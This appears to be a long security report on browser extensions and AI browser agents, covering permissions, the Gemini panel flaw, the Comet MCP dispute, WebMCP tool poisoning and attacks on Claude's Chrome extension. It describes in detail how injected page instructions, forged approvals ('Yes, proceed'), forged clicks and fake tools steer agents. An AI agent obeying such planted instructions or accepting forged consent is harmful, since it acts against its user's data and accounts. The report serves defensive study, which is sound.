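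An extension can rewrite requests by giving the browser rules, such as "block this address" or "remove this header". The browser applies them without showing the extension what the requests contain, which is better for privacy. But a rule can also redirect a request or remove headers that a site relies on for security, and the now-fixed flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel depended on request rewriting. Chromium's *DNR* explains that the variant with "HostAccess" in its name lets an extension use such rules without requesting the power to block content everywhere. This variant is narrower if the host list is short, but for an extension with access to all sites it only avoids a warning.

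Rules can also outlast the extension version that created them. Chrome for Developers' *browser.declarativeNetRequest* distinguishes static rules, which come in the package, from dynamic rules, which the extension adds while running. Dynamic rules survive browser restarts and extension updates. If a hijacked version adds one, the rule stays in force unless the publisher's clean replacement deletes it. Developers can avoid this by packaging their rules or by using session rules, which Chrome clears when the extension updates or the browser closes.

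The "debugger" permission connects an extension to the tools developers use to inspect pages. Chrome for Developers' *chrome.debugger* lists 27 groups of commands open to extensions, including those for reading network traffic, running JavaScript and simulating input. Programs that use these commands can open any site and read its data, so Chromium's engineers generally treat them as trusted, but add checks to keep extensions away from the user's files. ndevtk (2025), a security researcher, describes a flaw that bypassed those checks and let an extension with "debugger" and "pageCapture" read local files when the user had not allowed file access.

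Extensions can usually read a page and click simple buttons through "scripting", so most AI extensions don't need the debugger. Browser agents are harder to judge, because a legitimate one may need nearly all the permissions that spyware would use. Unit 42 describes an extension called Chrome MCP Server that requested access to the debugger, scripting and all sites, supposedly so that an AI could control the browser. Its developer advertised "100% local processing" in the store listing, but the extension connected to a remote server that could send it more than 30 commands, including one that ran code in whatever tab the user had open. A reviewer could not have told from the manifest alone whether it was an agent or a remote-control tool for an attacker. A developer who offers both summaries and browser control can at least put them in separate extensions, so that people who want only summaries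 don't have to grant debugger access.

Native messaging lets an extension exchange messages with a program on the computer. The extension declares the "nativeMessaging" permission, and the program places a file in the browser's folder that names the program and the extensions allowed to start it. When one of those extensions requests the program, the browser launches it and relays messages between them. The program runs with the user's own rights, outside the sandbox that confines web pages and extensions. Because the extension can use any function the program exposes to it, the program should accept only a few specific requests, such as "unlock this password", and not arbitrary commands. The developer can also make the permission optional and register the program only after the user turns the feature on.

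### The dispute over Claude Desktop

In April 2026, researchers disagreed over how much consent such a registration needs. In That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, Alexander Hanff describes finding an Anthropic native messaging file in the Brave browser's folder on his Mac. He had installed the Claude Desktop app but no Anthropic extension. The file allowed three extensions to start a helper program inside the app.

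On a second Mac, Hanff found identical files in the folders of seven browsers, only two of which were on the machine. Anthropic's documentation for its related Claude Code tool listed Brave and several of the others as unsupported. If a user deleted the files, the app wrote them again the next time it started. Its logs recorded 31 such installations.

Hanff considers this a breach of Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which covers storing information on a user's device. He accepts that the helper does nothing until a matching extension calls it. He worries that anyone who hijacks one of the three extensions would already have a route out of the browser.

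Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) rejects the word "spyware", noting that native messaging is a standard mechanism and this bridge needs a matching extension to work, but criticises Anthropic for enlarging the attack surface without telling users. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that another researcher, Noah Kenney, confirmed Hanff's finding but also disagreed with calling it spyware. Anthropic had made no public comment by 27 April.

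The bridge served Cowork, the desktop app's browser automation feature, according to jeffzwang in *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*. Trail of Bits' *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* explains that Claude Code registers a second bridge, and that the extension fails to connect when the wrong one starts.

Hanff overstates the case by calling the bridge "spyware", since nobody reported it collecting anything. He also assumes that a hijacker could run any code, but an extension can only send messages to the helper, and the result depends on which messages the helper acts on. His objection about consent is much stronger. Anthropic could have waited until the user installed the extension and then registered the helper only in that browser, which is one of the fixes Hanff proposes. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a later alternative, a browser inside the app that needs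 no extension and is separate from the user's tabs and logins.

### Permissions an update can add without asking

If an extension update would produce a permission warning that the user has not accepted, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. Otherwise, any new permissions take effect silently. A participant in *Will updating these permissions require users to re-enable the extension?* (2022), a thread on a forum for extension developers, says it is a common mistake to think that Chrome asks the user about every new permission.

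Chromium's engineers describe two kinds of permission that an update can add without a prompt. The first kind, which includes "cookies" and "scripting", has no warning. The second has a warning that is covered by a broader one the user has already accepted. An extension with access to all sites can gain the most permissions this way. The only warning for "proxy", which can send the user's traffic through another server, is the same all-sites warning, so by Chromium's rule an update could add "proxy" to such an extension without a prompt.

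Chrome also keeps a record of permissions the user has granted, even after an extension drops them. If version 1 of an extension has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 restores it, Chrome prompts people who started with version 2 but not people who installed version 1. An extension can likewise give up an optional permission after use and reclaim it later without a new prompt. Reviewers should therefore compare the full manifests of successive versions rather than rely on Chrome to point out the changes.

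### What Manifest V3 removed and what it left

Manifest V3, the current version of the manifest format, banned remotely hosted code. Under Manifest V2, an extension could download a script from its publisher's server and run it, so users might run code that the store had not reviewed. An extension must now include its code in the package. V3 also stopped most extensions from intercepting each web request and deciding in their own code whether to block or change it. They must give the browser rules for this instead, although extensions that an organisation installs by policy can still intercept requests. Extensions can still watch requests on sites for which they have permission.

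The ban applies only to code, so extensions can still download data. A publisher may legitimately send a list of sites, a set of rules or a switch that turns on a feature, which the code in the package then acts on. ModHeader's list of browsers could also have come from a server, and the collection would then have begun without any change to the package.

Some configuration files that extensions download contain executable code. Unit 42 examined a Chinese translation extension that fetched a proxy auto-configuration file each time it started. These files contain JavaScript that chooses a proxy server for each request. The publisher could change the file at any time to route any part of a user's traffic through a server of its choosing, without submitting an update for the store to check. Translation doesn't require control over proxy settings, so the "proxy" permission in the manifest was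 a visible warning sign.

Other publishers broke the ban outright. Clean Master included its own interpreter for downloaded code, and Chrome MCP Server ran text from its server as code in the user's open tab. Chrome blocks the simplest ways of running remote code, but it can't recognise every program that behaves like an interpreter. Reviewers have to find each place where an extension downloads data and work out the worst that data could cause. Developers can make this easier by accepting only a fixed set of values. Either way, the downloaded data cannot give the extension more access than its permissions allow.

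### A page summariser before and after

A hypothetical extension sends the text of a page to an AI service and shows a summary. Its first manifest is typical of developers who request whatever access makes the code easiest to write.

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Page Summariser",
  "version": "4.1",
  "permissions": ["tabs", "scripting", "cookies", "storage"],
  "host_permissions": ["<all_urls>"],
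  "content_scripts": [
    { "matches": ["<all_urls>"], "js": ["reader.js"] }
  ],
  "background": { "service_worker": "worker.js" },
  "action": { "default_title": "Summarise" }
}
```

The extension doesn't need any of these lines, though each has an innocent explanation. The content script prepares the text of each page in case the user wants a summary, and "tabs" supplies the page's title. But the user wants a summary only after clicking the button, and "activeTab" then gives access to both the text and the title. "cookies" shows whether the user is signed in to the summary service, which the service can check itself.

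```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Page Summariser",
  "version": "5.0",
  "permissions": ["activeTab", "scripting", "storage"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://api.summariser.example/*"],
  "externally_connectable": { "ids": [] },
  "background": { "service_worker": "worker.js" },
  "action": { "default_title": "Summarise this page" }
}
```

The empty "ids" list stops other extensions from sending messages to this one. If the developer switched to Chrome's built-in language model, they could also remove the host permission.

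Suppose an attacker takes over the publisher's account. With the first manifest, a malicious update could copy the session cookies of every site where the user is signed in. It could also read each page as it opened and change what the user saw, for example by replacing the account number on an invoice. The user would not have to click anything, and Chrome would show no prompt.

With the second manifest, the attacker gets access to a page only when the user asks for a summary. They can then read and alter that page, and act on it as the user, until the user leaves the site. They also get whatever the extension has stored. This is still serious for someone who summarises confidential documents all day. The host list doesn't stop the attacker from sending the text to their own server, because the list restricts which sites the extension can read, and the attacker's server will accept anything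 sent to it. To reach other sites in the background, the attacker would have to request permission for them, and Chrome would then disable the extension and ask the user to approve the change.

People who used version 4.1 have less protection. Chrome keeps a record that they granted all-sites access, so a hijacked version 5.1 could restore it without a prompt. Removing and reinstalling the extension should clear the old grant. Users can also limit an extension's access to chosen sites, or to when they click it, in Chrome's settings. Chrome then withholds access to other sites even if a hijacked update requests it in its manifest.

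### Why permission lists understate the risk to AI chats

A content script on a chat site can read and change both the user's prompts and the AI's answers. Chrome warns that the extension can access data on that one site, as it would for a recipe site, even though a chat may contain source code, medical questions or a company's plans. The extensions that copied chats from millions of users needed no unusual permissions.

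If the chat site also controls an agent, the access can extend to the user's computer. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports a test by Forever Security in which an extension that could run scripts only on claude.ai got the Claude Desktop app to install and run a program. The extension posed as the user in Dispatch, a function for sending the app tasks from elsewhere, and gave both the instructions and the approvals. The attack required Dispatch to be on, and the researchers reported no real cases. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and has closed Dispatch to new users. A reviewer could not have learned from the extension's manifest that access to claude.ai could lead to the user's files.

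An extension can do as much harm by changing an answer as by reading it. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) studied programmers who ask ChatGPT for code. The researchers' test extension passed each prompt to a second model that they controlled, which wrote an insecure version of the same program. The user saw ChatGPT's genuine answer, but the "copy" button put the insecure version on the clipboard. The extension needed access to the clipboard, a content script on the ChatGPT site and a connection to the researchers' server.

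Thirteen participants used ChatGPT with this extension to write two short Python programs, one that stored website comments and one that encrypted text. Ten submitted code containing both planted flaws. One participant noticed that the pasted text was wrong and submitted code without the flaws, but blamed something an earlier participant had left on the clipboard. In a second test, without the extension, the researchers planted instructions in the account's ChatGPT settings, as someone with a stolen password could. Seven of eight participants submitted code with both flaws.

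The study had only 21 participants, most of them graduate students with security training, who worked on set tasks in a laboratory. The extension could replace code only when an answer contained a single piece of code in a given language. The tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A better model would not have protected these users from the extension, because it replaced the code after ChatGPT had answered, but newer models might resist the planted settings more often.

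Programming expertise made no statistically significant difference. Participants who more often considered that an AI's output might be malicious missed fewer flaws, but with so few people this is only weak evidence. Ryu and colleagues suggest analysing the code after it leaves the chat and before anyone runs it, which would work regardless of how the flaw got in. They concede that such tools miss some flaws and raise many false alarms. Reading the answer carefully on the chat page would not have helped against the extension, because the answer there was correct.

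### Do users and reviewers act on warnings?

Google tells developers that people are more likely to install an extension with few warnings, but gives no figures. If that is right, warnings have some effect, and developers have a commercial reason to request less access. Attackers would have the same reason to choose permissions that produce no warning.

Broad permission requests do not deter everyone, as the popularity of Urban VPN Proxy showed. Ryu and colleagues point to ChatGPT for Google, which had more than two million downloads and much more access to sensitive data than their own extension needed. We cannot tell from install counts whether these users ignored the warnings, misunderstood them or decided the extension was worth the risk. The warnings would not have helped them much anyway, because an honest ad blocker and one that spies on its users can trigger the same warning.

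Browser agents make the decision harder still. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reviewed the site permissions and confirmation prompts in Anthropic's browser agent and doubts that ordinary users can reasonably be expected to make good security decisions about such tools. He did not measure this, but his opinion fits the Dispatch test, where even an expert could not have learned the risk from the warning.

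Professional reviewers have more information but still approve excessive requests. The translation extension and Chrome MCP Server were among 18 high-risk AI extensions that Unit 42 reported to Google, which then removed them or warned their owners. The translator's manifest had listed proxy control and traffic monitoring, so anyone could have checked those requests against the task of translating a page.

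## Keeping extensions away from the browser's built-in agent

Narrow permissions limit what an extension can do by itself. They offer much less protection if the extension can use the browser's built-in agent, which may be able to read local files or act on any site where the user is signed in. The company that builds the browser has to prevent this, because users and extension developers can't. Anyone who chooses a browser for other people should check whether the company has done so.

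### The Gemini panel flaw

In 2025 Gal Weizman of Unit 42 found that an extension could run its own code inside Chrome's Gemini side panel. The flaw is now known as CVE-2026-0628.

The panel displays a web app, gemini.google.com/app, which users can also open in a tab. Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter the app in a tab with the same request rules that ad blockers use, and Unit 42 calls this trivial. But the rules also applied to the panel's requests, so an extension could get its own JavaScript into the panel and use the powers that Chrome gives the app only there. In its report to Google, Unit 42 demonstrated that an ordinary extension could:

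- start the camera and microphone without the user's consent
- reach local files and directories
- take screenshots of tabs showing any HTTPS site
- display a phishing page in the panel, which users would take for part of the browser.

The user only had to open Gemini. A reviewer reading the extension's manifest would have found permission to rewrite requests, but nothing about cameras or files.

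Unit 42 says it reported the flaw on 23 October 2025 and that Google released a fix in early January 2026. Chrome's release note, quoted in Rapid7's *FreeBSD* (2026), dates the report to 23 November. Google took about ten or six weeks to release the fix, depending on which report date is correct. The first safe version was 143.0.7499.192, according to *CVE-2026-0628 Detail* in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD.

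### Listing protected components or denying access by default

Chrome's security model already forbade extensions from controlling parts of the browser, but Chrome did not enforce this rule everywhere. The NVD entry attributes the flaw to "insufficient policy enforcement" in the WebView tag, an element that displays web content inside another program's interface.

A browser maker can enforce such a rule by keeping a list of components that extensions may not touch. This is easy to add to an existing browser because extensions keep working everywhere else. But each team that builds a new component has to remember to add it to the list and block every interface through which an extension might interfere, including request rules, injected scripts and the debugger, and nothing visibly breaks if the team misses one.

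A list of web addresses is particularly unsuitable because extensions need access to gemini.google.com in a tab but must not have it in the panel. The browser therefore has to check where the page is loaded as well as its address. Checks on names can also have bugs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-17976 chromium-browser* (2026) records a flaw, fixed in Chrome 151, that let a malicious extension bypass an access control with a crafted domain name. Chrome's engineers rated it low severity.

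The alternative is for the browser to deny extensions access by default. Extensions then work only on ordinary tabs and the frames inside them, and a team that wants to open another component to extensions has to do so deliberately. If the team forgets, a feature is missing and users complain, which is much better than leaving a component exposed by mistake.

Under default denial, an ad blocker can't filter the agent's panel, and a company's monitoring extension can't see what employees paste into it. The browser maker may have to provide those functions itself. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes data-loss checks that Google already sells to businesses, which run in the browser and cover agents as well as people. Default denial is worth the inconvenience for a component that can read local files and switch on the camera.

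To check whether extensions can reach a browser's built-in agent, an evaluator can install a harmless extension that blocks images and adds a coloured border to every page, then open the agent's panel. If images in the panel disappear or the border appears there, extensions can reach the agent. If neither happens, other interfaces may still be open to extensions.

### The dispute over Comet

In the Gemini case, an outside extension reached a privileged part of the browser. The privileged part of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, was itself an extension. The browser security company SquareX reported on 19 November 2025 that this extension could start programs on the user's computer.

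Comet could execute local commands through an interface named "chrome.perplexity.mcp.addStdioServer". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, including programs on the same computer. According to SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, Comet installed two extensions of its own. Comet Agentic carried out the agent's actions, and Comet Analytics processed browser data and monitored Comet Agentic. Neither appeared on the browser's extensions page, and users could not turn them off. Both could communicate only with perplexity.ai and its subdomains.

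SquareX's demonstration had four steps.

1. The researchers copied the Analytics extension's key from the developer console and used it to give a malicious extension the same identifier.
2. They turned on developer mode and sideloaded the malicious extension in place of the original.
3. The malicious extension injected a script into a perplexity.ai page, and the script passed a command to Comet Agentic.
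4. Comet Agentic used the MCP interface to run WannaCry, a well-known piece of ransomware.

Perplexity called this "fake security research". According to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, the company argued that the video showed a person loading malware by hand, and that a realistic attack would need a Perplexity employee with access to the production system. Perplexity also said that users must agree before Comet installs a local MCP program and must confirm its later commands. SquareX replied that its researchers never saw a prompt. SquareX says it sent a bug report on 4 November and heard nothing, while Perplexity says it could not open the report and got no answer when it asked for access.

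Perplexity is right that the demonstration required a lot of help from the user. An attacker who can persuade someone to switch on developer mode and load an extension can often also persuade them to run a program. SquareX accepts that this was only a way to show the interface at work without breaking into Perplexity. SquareX's head of research, Nishant Sharma, says in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* that a real attacker would more likely intercept network traffic or use cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets outsiders run their own script on a legitimate site.

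Perplexity's objections to the video do not address this point. If SquareX is right, a cross-site scripting flaw on perplexity.ai could have endangered a Comet user's whole computer, whereas in an ordinary browser it would endanger the user's Perplexity account. Both accounts of consent could be accurate if Comet asked for consent in its normal setup screens but the underlying interface did not check that the user had given it. SquareX, which sells a product that protects against such attacks, says that researchers elsewhere reproduced the attack and that it worked on Comet for macOS and Windows without special configuration.

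After SquareX published its report, Perplexity disabled the interface in an update it did not announce. It later confirmed the change to Help Net Security, attributing it to an "abundance of caution". Perplexity told SecurityWeek that it knew of no attacks on Comet users.

### Requirements for built-in extensions

Four requirements follow from the Comet case, and they apply to any browser whose agent runs partly as an extension.

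- **Users can see and remove built-in extensions.** The extensions page should list each one with its permissions. If the agent can't work without an extension, removing it should switch off the agent and leave the rest of the browser working.
- **No website can trigger a local command.** This includes the browser maker's own site, since an attacker may find a flaw in it or steal an employee's login. Users who want to connect a local program can do so in the browser's settings, which no web page should be able to operate.
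- **The browser asks before it starts each new program.** The prompt should show the exact command and appear in a window that pages and extensions can neither draw nor click. The check belongs in the code that starts the program, so that no caller can skip it.
- **Nobody can replace a core component by sideloading.** A sideloaded copy can carry another extension's identifier, so the browser should reserve the identifiers of its own components and reject any other package that uses them, even in developer mode.

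Blocking the path from websites matters most because it would have stopped SquareX's demonstration at the third step and would also stop an attacker who had taken over perplexity.ai without using an extension. A visible list of extensions would have let administrators discover the interface before outside researchers did, but it would not have prevented either attack.

### What Google's limits on its agent can stop

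An extension that can't reach the agent can still change the pages the agent reads. To limit what a misled agent can do, Google restricts the sites it may use and has a second model check its actions.

Parker calls the site limits Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins. The agent may only read pages from some of these origins, while on others it may also click and type. Chrome doesn't show the model any frame from an origin outside these sets. The agent can send information it has read only to origins where it is allowed to act. The gating function never receives web content, so instructions hidden in a page can't influence it directly.

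Chrome also checks web addresses, because a misled agent could leak private data by putting it into an address and opening the page. The agent can open an address written by the model only if that address is known and public.

The second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that doesn't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, which protects it from hidden instructions but leaves it with less information. After a veto, the agent plans again, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks. The agent is also supposed to pause before making purchases or sending messages.

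Parker wrote in December 2025 that Google's first version tracked only the origins where the agent may act, with no separate set for those it may read. In August 2026, Berschadski described the agent as confined to origins relevant to the task and did not mention a separate set for reading.

Google designed these measures mainly against hostile web content, and they stop some attacks by extensions better than others. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy printer paper, and a malicious extension can access the shop's site but not the user's webmail.

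The extension could insert instructions into the shop's page for the agent to open the webmail and paste the latest messages into a product review. Google's measures suit this attack well. The gating function should block the webmail site, since buying paper has nothing to do with email, and the critic should veto the review. A stranger could try the same attack by posting a comment on the shop's site.

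If the extension instead swaps the delivery address, the agent stays on the right site and does what the user asked. The critic is unlikely to reject the action because it can't see that the page has changed. The extension could also change what a button does, so that when the agent clicks "Add to cart", the extension's script submits a different order. A confirmation prompt helps only if the user notices the wrong detail, and the details in the prompt may come from the altered page.

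Google's measures don't limit what the extension does with its own permissions. The extension can read the card number the agent types into the shop's page, just as it could if the user typed it. The measures would not have contained the Gemini panel flaw either, since code in the panel could use the camera without the agent proposing an action.

Browser makers could close some of these gaps by suspending extensions in the tab where the agent works. But this would also suspend ad blockers, and advertisements are one way outsiders plant instructions for the agent. A reasonable compromise would be to suspend every extension except those the user or an administrator has approved for agent tasks.

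### A comparison of seven browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested whether browser agents respect the barriers between origins. They built test websites on separate domains and questioned seven agents about them by hand in January and February 2026. They tested OpenAI's Atlas both with and without its Agent Mode. The table shows some of their results.

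| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, with auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
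| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The agents that read frames from other origins can also type, and data theft requires both abilities. In the researchers' example, a malicious page embeds a frame from another site and contains an instruction to include that frame in any summary and enter the summary into a form. When the user asks for a summary, the form sends the frame's contents to the attacker. Many sensitive sites refuse to load inside another site's frame, so the researchers worry more about the reverse attack, in which a malicious advertisement steals content from the page around it.

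Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the theft in both directions on Atlas in Agent Mode. They found that Gemini, Claude and Comet had the necessary abilities, but they found no working prompt injection for those three. Their simple test was to tell each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, and the other three refused. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a fair criticism of the demonstration, but the researchers were testing what happens once an injection succeeds. They argue that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

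Firefox had the most cautious design. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, Firefox writes a prompt, visible in the chat, that contains the text of the outer page and leaves out any embedded frames. This protection comes from the browser's structure, whereas the refusals by Gemini, Claude and Comet came from the models' training. A cleverer prompt might overcome those refusals. The tests did not always show which kind of protection was at work. Atlas without Agent Mode ignored frames in the final tests but had sometimes included them in earlier ones, which suggests that the limit was not structural.

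Chrome's result fits Parker's account of the first version, which had no separate limit on reading. It doesn't prove that account, because the gating function might have classified the test frame as relevant to the user's question.

Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the page displayed as dots, and could run JavaScript in any page or frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner attribute the second ability to its being an extension with access to all sites. In their paper, they recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their project page, they advise caution, especially with Claude for Chrome.

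False information can also spread between sites through the agent's memory, without any hidden instruction. An agent that summarised a fake bank page might later give the user that page's phone number. Atlas, Gemini and Comet all drew on chat history across tabs.

The attackers in this study are websites, but a malicious extension can start the same attacks more easily because it doesn't have to attract visitors. It can insert instructions into a legitimate page the user already trusts. An extension with access to one recipe site could then use the agent to reach sites for which it has no permission. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, which would limit the extension's access to other sites but would not protect the recipe site itself.

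### WebMCP and tools that an extension can add

With WebMCP, pages offer agents a list of tools, so the agent depends on that list as well as on the page's text. The interface is still changing. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, is neither a W3C standard nor on the path to becoming one. In August, *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reported that Chrome's public trial would run through version 156, and that Firefox and Safari had not committed to support WebMCP. Google's *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), dated 26 November, still links to trials for both websites and extensions and describes a function planned for Chrome 160. Microsoft's *WebMCP* gave 17 November as the expiry date of a separate trial in Edge. According to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last*, support in Gemini itself was still "coming soon" in mid-2026.

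In WebMCP, a page adds a tool by calling "registerTool" with the function the tool will run. An agent lists the tools with "getTools" and uses one with "executeTool". Extensions can also list and use tools, because Google wants agents in extensions to work with WebMCP. One such extension, *WebMCP Bridge* in the Chrome Web Store, gathers the tools from all active tabs and offers them to AI assistants through a server on the user's computer. A site can limit which other origins may use a tool, but those limits do not keep out an extension with access to the page.

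An extension can also add tools. If it has permission to inject a script into the page's main world, the browser treats that script as part of the page, so the script can call "registerTool" and the new tool appears under the site's own origin. If the script runs before the page's scripts, it can replace "registerTool" with its own version and rewrite each tool as the site registers it. Urban VPN's extension replaced "fetch" in the same way to copy chats.

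Experiments with malicious page scripts suggest how well this could work. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attacker controlled a third-party script, such as an advertising component, on an otherwise legitimate page. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four tasks, including a shop checkout and a driver update. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and sent it data from the task.

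When the script registered a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the legitimate one was registered, the attack succeeded every time. The agents completed only 17% of these tasks, so a user might notice something was wrong. Newer models would probably do no better if they were given only the malicious version. Adding a separate tool described as a required step succeeded 59% of the time on average, but the agents still completed 81% of the tasks. The success of this second attack depends more on the model, ranging from 38% for Claude to 78% for GPT-5.4.

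In a separate test, replacing a tool always worked before the agent started and never worked after the agent had read the tool list. A content script can run before the page's own code, so an extension would often be able to replace a tool early enough. The function planned for Chrome 160 lets a page ask agents to wait up to ten seconds while it registers tools. Site developers need this for slow pages, but an injected script could use the delay too.

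A site can also mislead an agent by falsely labeling a tool as read-only, which means that the tool changes nothing. When Lee and colleagues added only this label to an otherwise neutral malicious tool, its average success rate rose from 0% to 87%. Google advises agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only label clearly indicates otherwise, and notes that its example extension always trusts the labels. A false label could therefore attract the agent and remove the confirmation that might have stopped it.

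*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, proposes a remedy. The browser gives whoever registers a tool an unforgeable handle, and only the holder can replace or remove that tool. In tests, this reduced the success rate of such attacks from 100% to 0%. It does not stop a script from adding a new tool or claiming a tool name before another script does. The researchers also used a second model, which could not call tools, to inspect tool descriptions and results before the main agent used them. This blocked all 80 attacks hidden in descriptions and 78 of 80 hidden in results. The other two succeeded because the tool's name led the agent to call it before the inspection had finished, so the researchers suggest delaying all calls until the inspection is complete.

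The Phalanx study excludes extensions on the grounds that they run in an isolated world, but scripts that extensions inject into the main world are not isolated. Handles would protect a site's tools from such a script only if it runs after the site has registered them. A script that runs earlier could intercept the registration and keep the handle.

Recent versions of WebMCP list each tool's origin, which helps an agent distinguish the page's tools from those of an embedded frame, but the origin doesn't show whether the site or an extension wrote the tool. The browser injects extension scripts itself, so it could warn the agent when a page contains one, but if the user has an extension that runs on all sites, the warning would apply to almost every page. Browser makers would do better to treat tool descriptions and labels as untrusted page text. Before a tool spends money, sends a message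 or deletes anything, the browser should ask the user for approval in its own window and show the exact values the agent is about to send. An extension that has replaced the tool's function can still do something else with those values, so for payments the bank or shop should confirm the final order with the user through a separate channel, such as its phone app.

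## Securing the commands an agent extension accepts

A browser maker can shield its built-in agent from extensions. When the agent is an extension, its developer has to build that protection into the extension's code, by deciding who may send it commands, what the commands may contain and when the user must approve them. Anthropic's Claude extension shows how hard this is. Between December 2025 and May 2026, three security companies reported ways to give Claude commands the user had not issued. Anthropic's first two rounds of fixes each left a gap that the next company reported.

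### ShadowPrompt: a wildcard in the sender list

The manifest entry "externally_connectable" controls who may send messages to an extension. It lists other extensions under "ids" and web pages, as address patterns, under "matches". Chrome passes each accepted message to the extension along with its source, and the extension's code determines how to handle it.

Anthropic's list allowed every subdomain of claude.ai. In December 2025 Koi found that one type of message, meant for a demonstration for new users, could contain any text, which the extension passed to Claude as though the user had typed it. More than three million people had the extension at the time.

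One of the subdomains hosted code from Arkose Labs, a supplier of CAPTCHAs (tests that tell people from bots). The current version was sound, but an old version was still online. The old version didn't check who sent it messages, and it displayed their text as HTML, which let an outsider run a script on the subdomain. Any website could load the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and use it to send Claude instructions. The user only had to visit the site. In Koi's demonstration, which it named ShadowPrompt, the attacker gained lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts.

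Koi reported the flaw on 26 December, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a fix that made the extension accept messages only from the exact origin https://claude.ai. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the fixed version as 1.0.41. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions were still exposed to the flaw in the CAPTCHA. Arkose Labs fixed its code on 19 February.

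A wildcard covers subdomains that a company lets suppliers use or has forgotten about, as well as any it creates later. The people who run those subdomains may not know that an agent accepts commands from them.

### ClaudeBleed: another extension inside the trusted page

An exact origin identifies the page that sent a message, but not the script. If another extension runs a content script in the main world of claude.ai, Chrome reports that script's messages as coming from claude.ai. On 27 April 2026 LayerX reported that version 1.0.69 of the Claude extension accepted such messages, and that they could still contain free text. LayerX's test extension got Claude to share a Drive file with an outsider, send an email and take source code from a private GitHub repository. Press reports call the flaw ClaudeBleed.

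LayerX's test extension had an empty permission list, and LayerX describes it as having no permissions at all. But it needed a content script on claude.ai, and Chrome normally warns users about an extension's access to a site. The description is fair in that the extension had not been granted access to Gmail, Drive or GitHub and reached all three through Claude.

Claude was supposed to ask the user before taking sensitive actions such as sending email. LayerX bypassed this check by repeating "Yes, proceed" through the same channel until Claude went ahead. Claude could not distinguish the user's consent from a message someone else sent in the user's name.

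Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already knew of the problem and that an upcoming release would remove the code that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, still contained that code. Anthropic had instead added an approval prompt in the extension's side panel, where other extensions can't click.

The new prompt worked in the default mode, "Ask before acting", but it did not appear in "Act without asking" mode, where the original attack still worked. LayerX also found that another extension could open a second Claude panel that acted without asking, even if the user had chosen the default mode.

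### Manifold's finding: fixed tasks without a real click

By version 1.0.72, Anthropic's extension no longer accepted free text from the page, which could only start one of nine tasks whose wording was stored in the extension. According to The Hacker News, three were practice prompts for new users and three operated DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three worked with the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document, including its comments. In the Gmail task, Claude looks for promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*.

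This was a substantial improvement, because an attacker could no longer tell Claude to share a file with a stranger. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that Anthropic had restricted which requests could be made without restricting who could make them.

The security company Manifold Security found that the extension started a task when it detected a click on a button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script in the event's "isTrusted" property. The extension did not check this property, so another extension on the page could create the button and the click, and so start a task.

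Manifold also found that the side panel took its permission mode from its URL. If the URL contained a particular setting, the panel skipped all permission checks. A red banner warned the user only after the session had started. Manifold knew of no way for an outsider to open the panel with that URL, because only the extension could construct it.

Manifold scored the forged click 7.7 out of 10, or "high", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in the default mode, where the user still had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. With "Act without asking" switched on, the task ran with no prompt, and the score rose to 9.6, or "critical". These scores come from Manifold, which found the flaw. As of 14 July, neither flaw had an entry in the public CVE catalogue.

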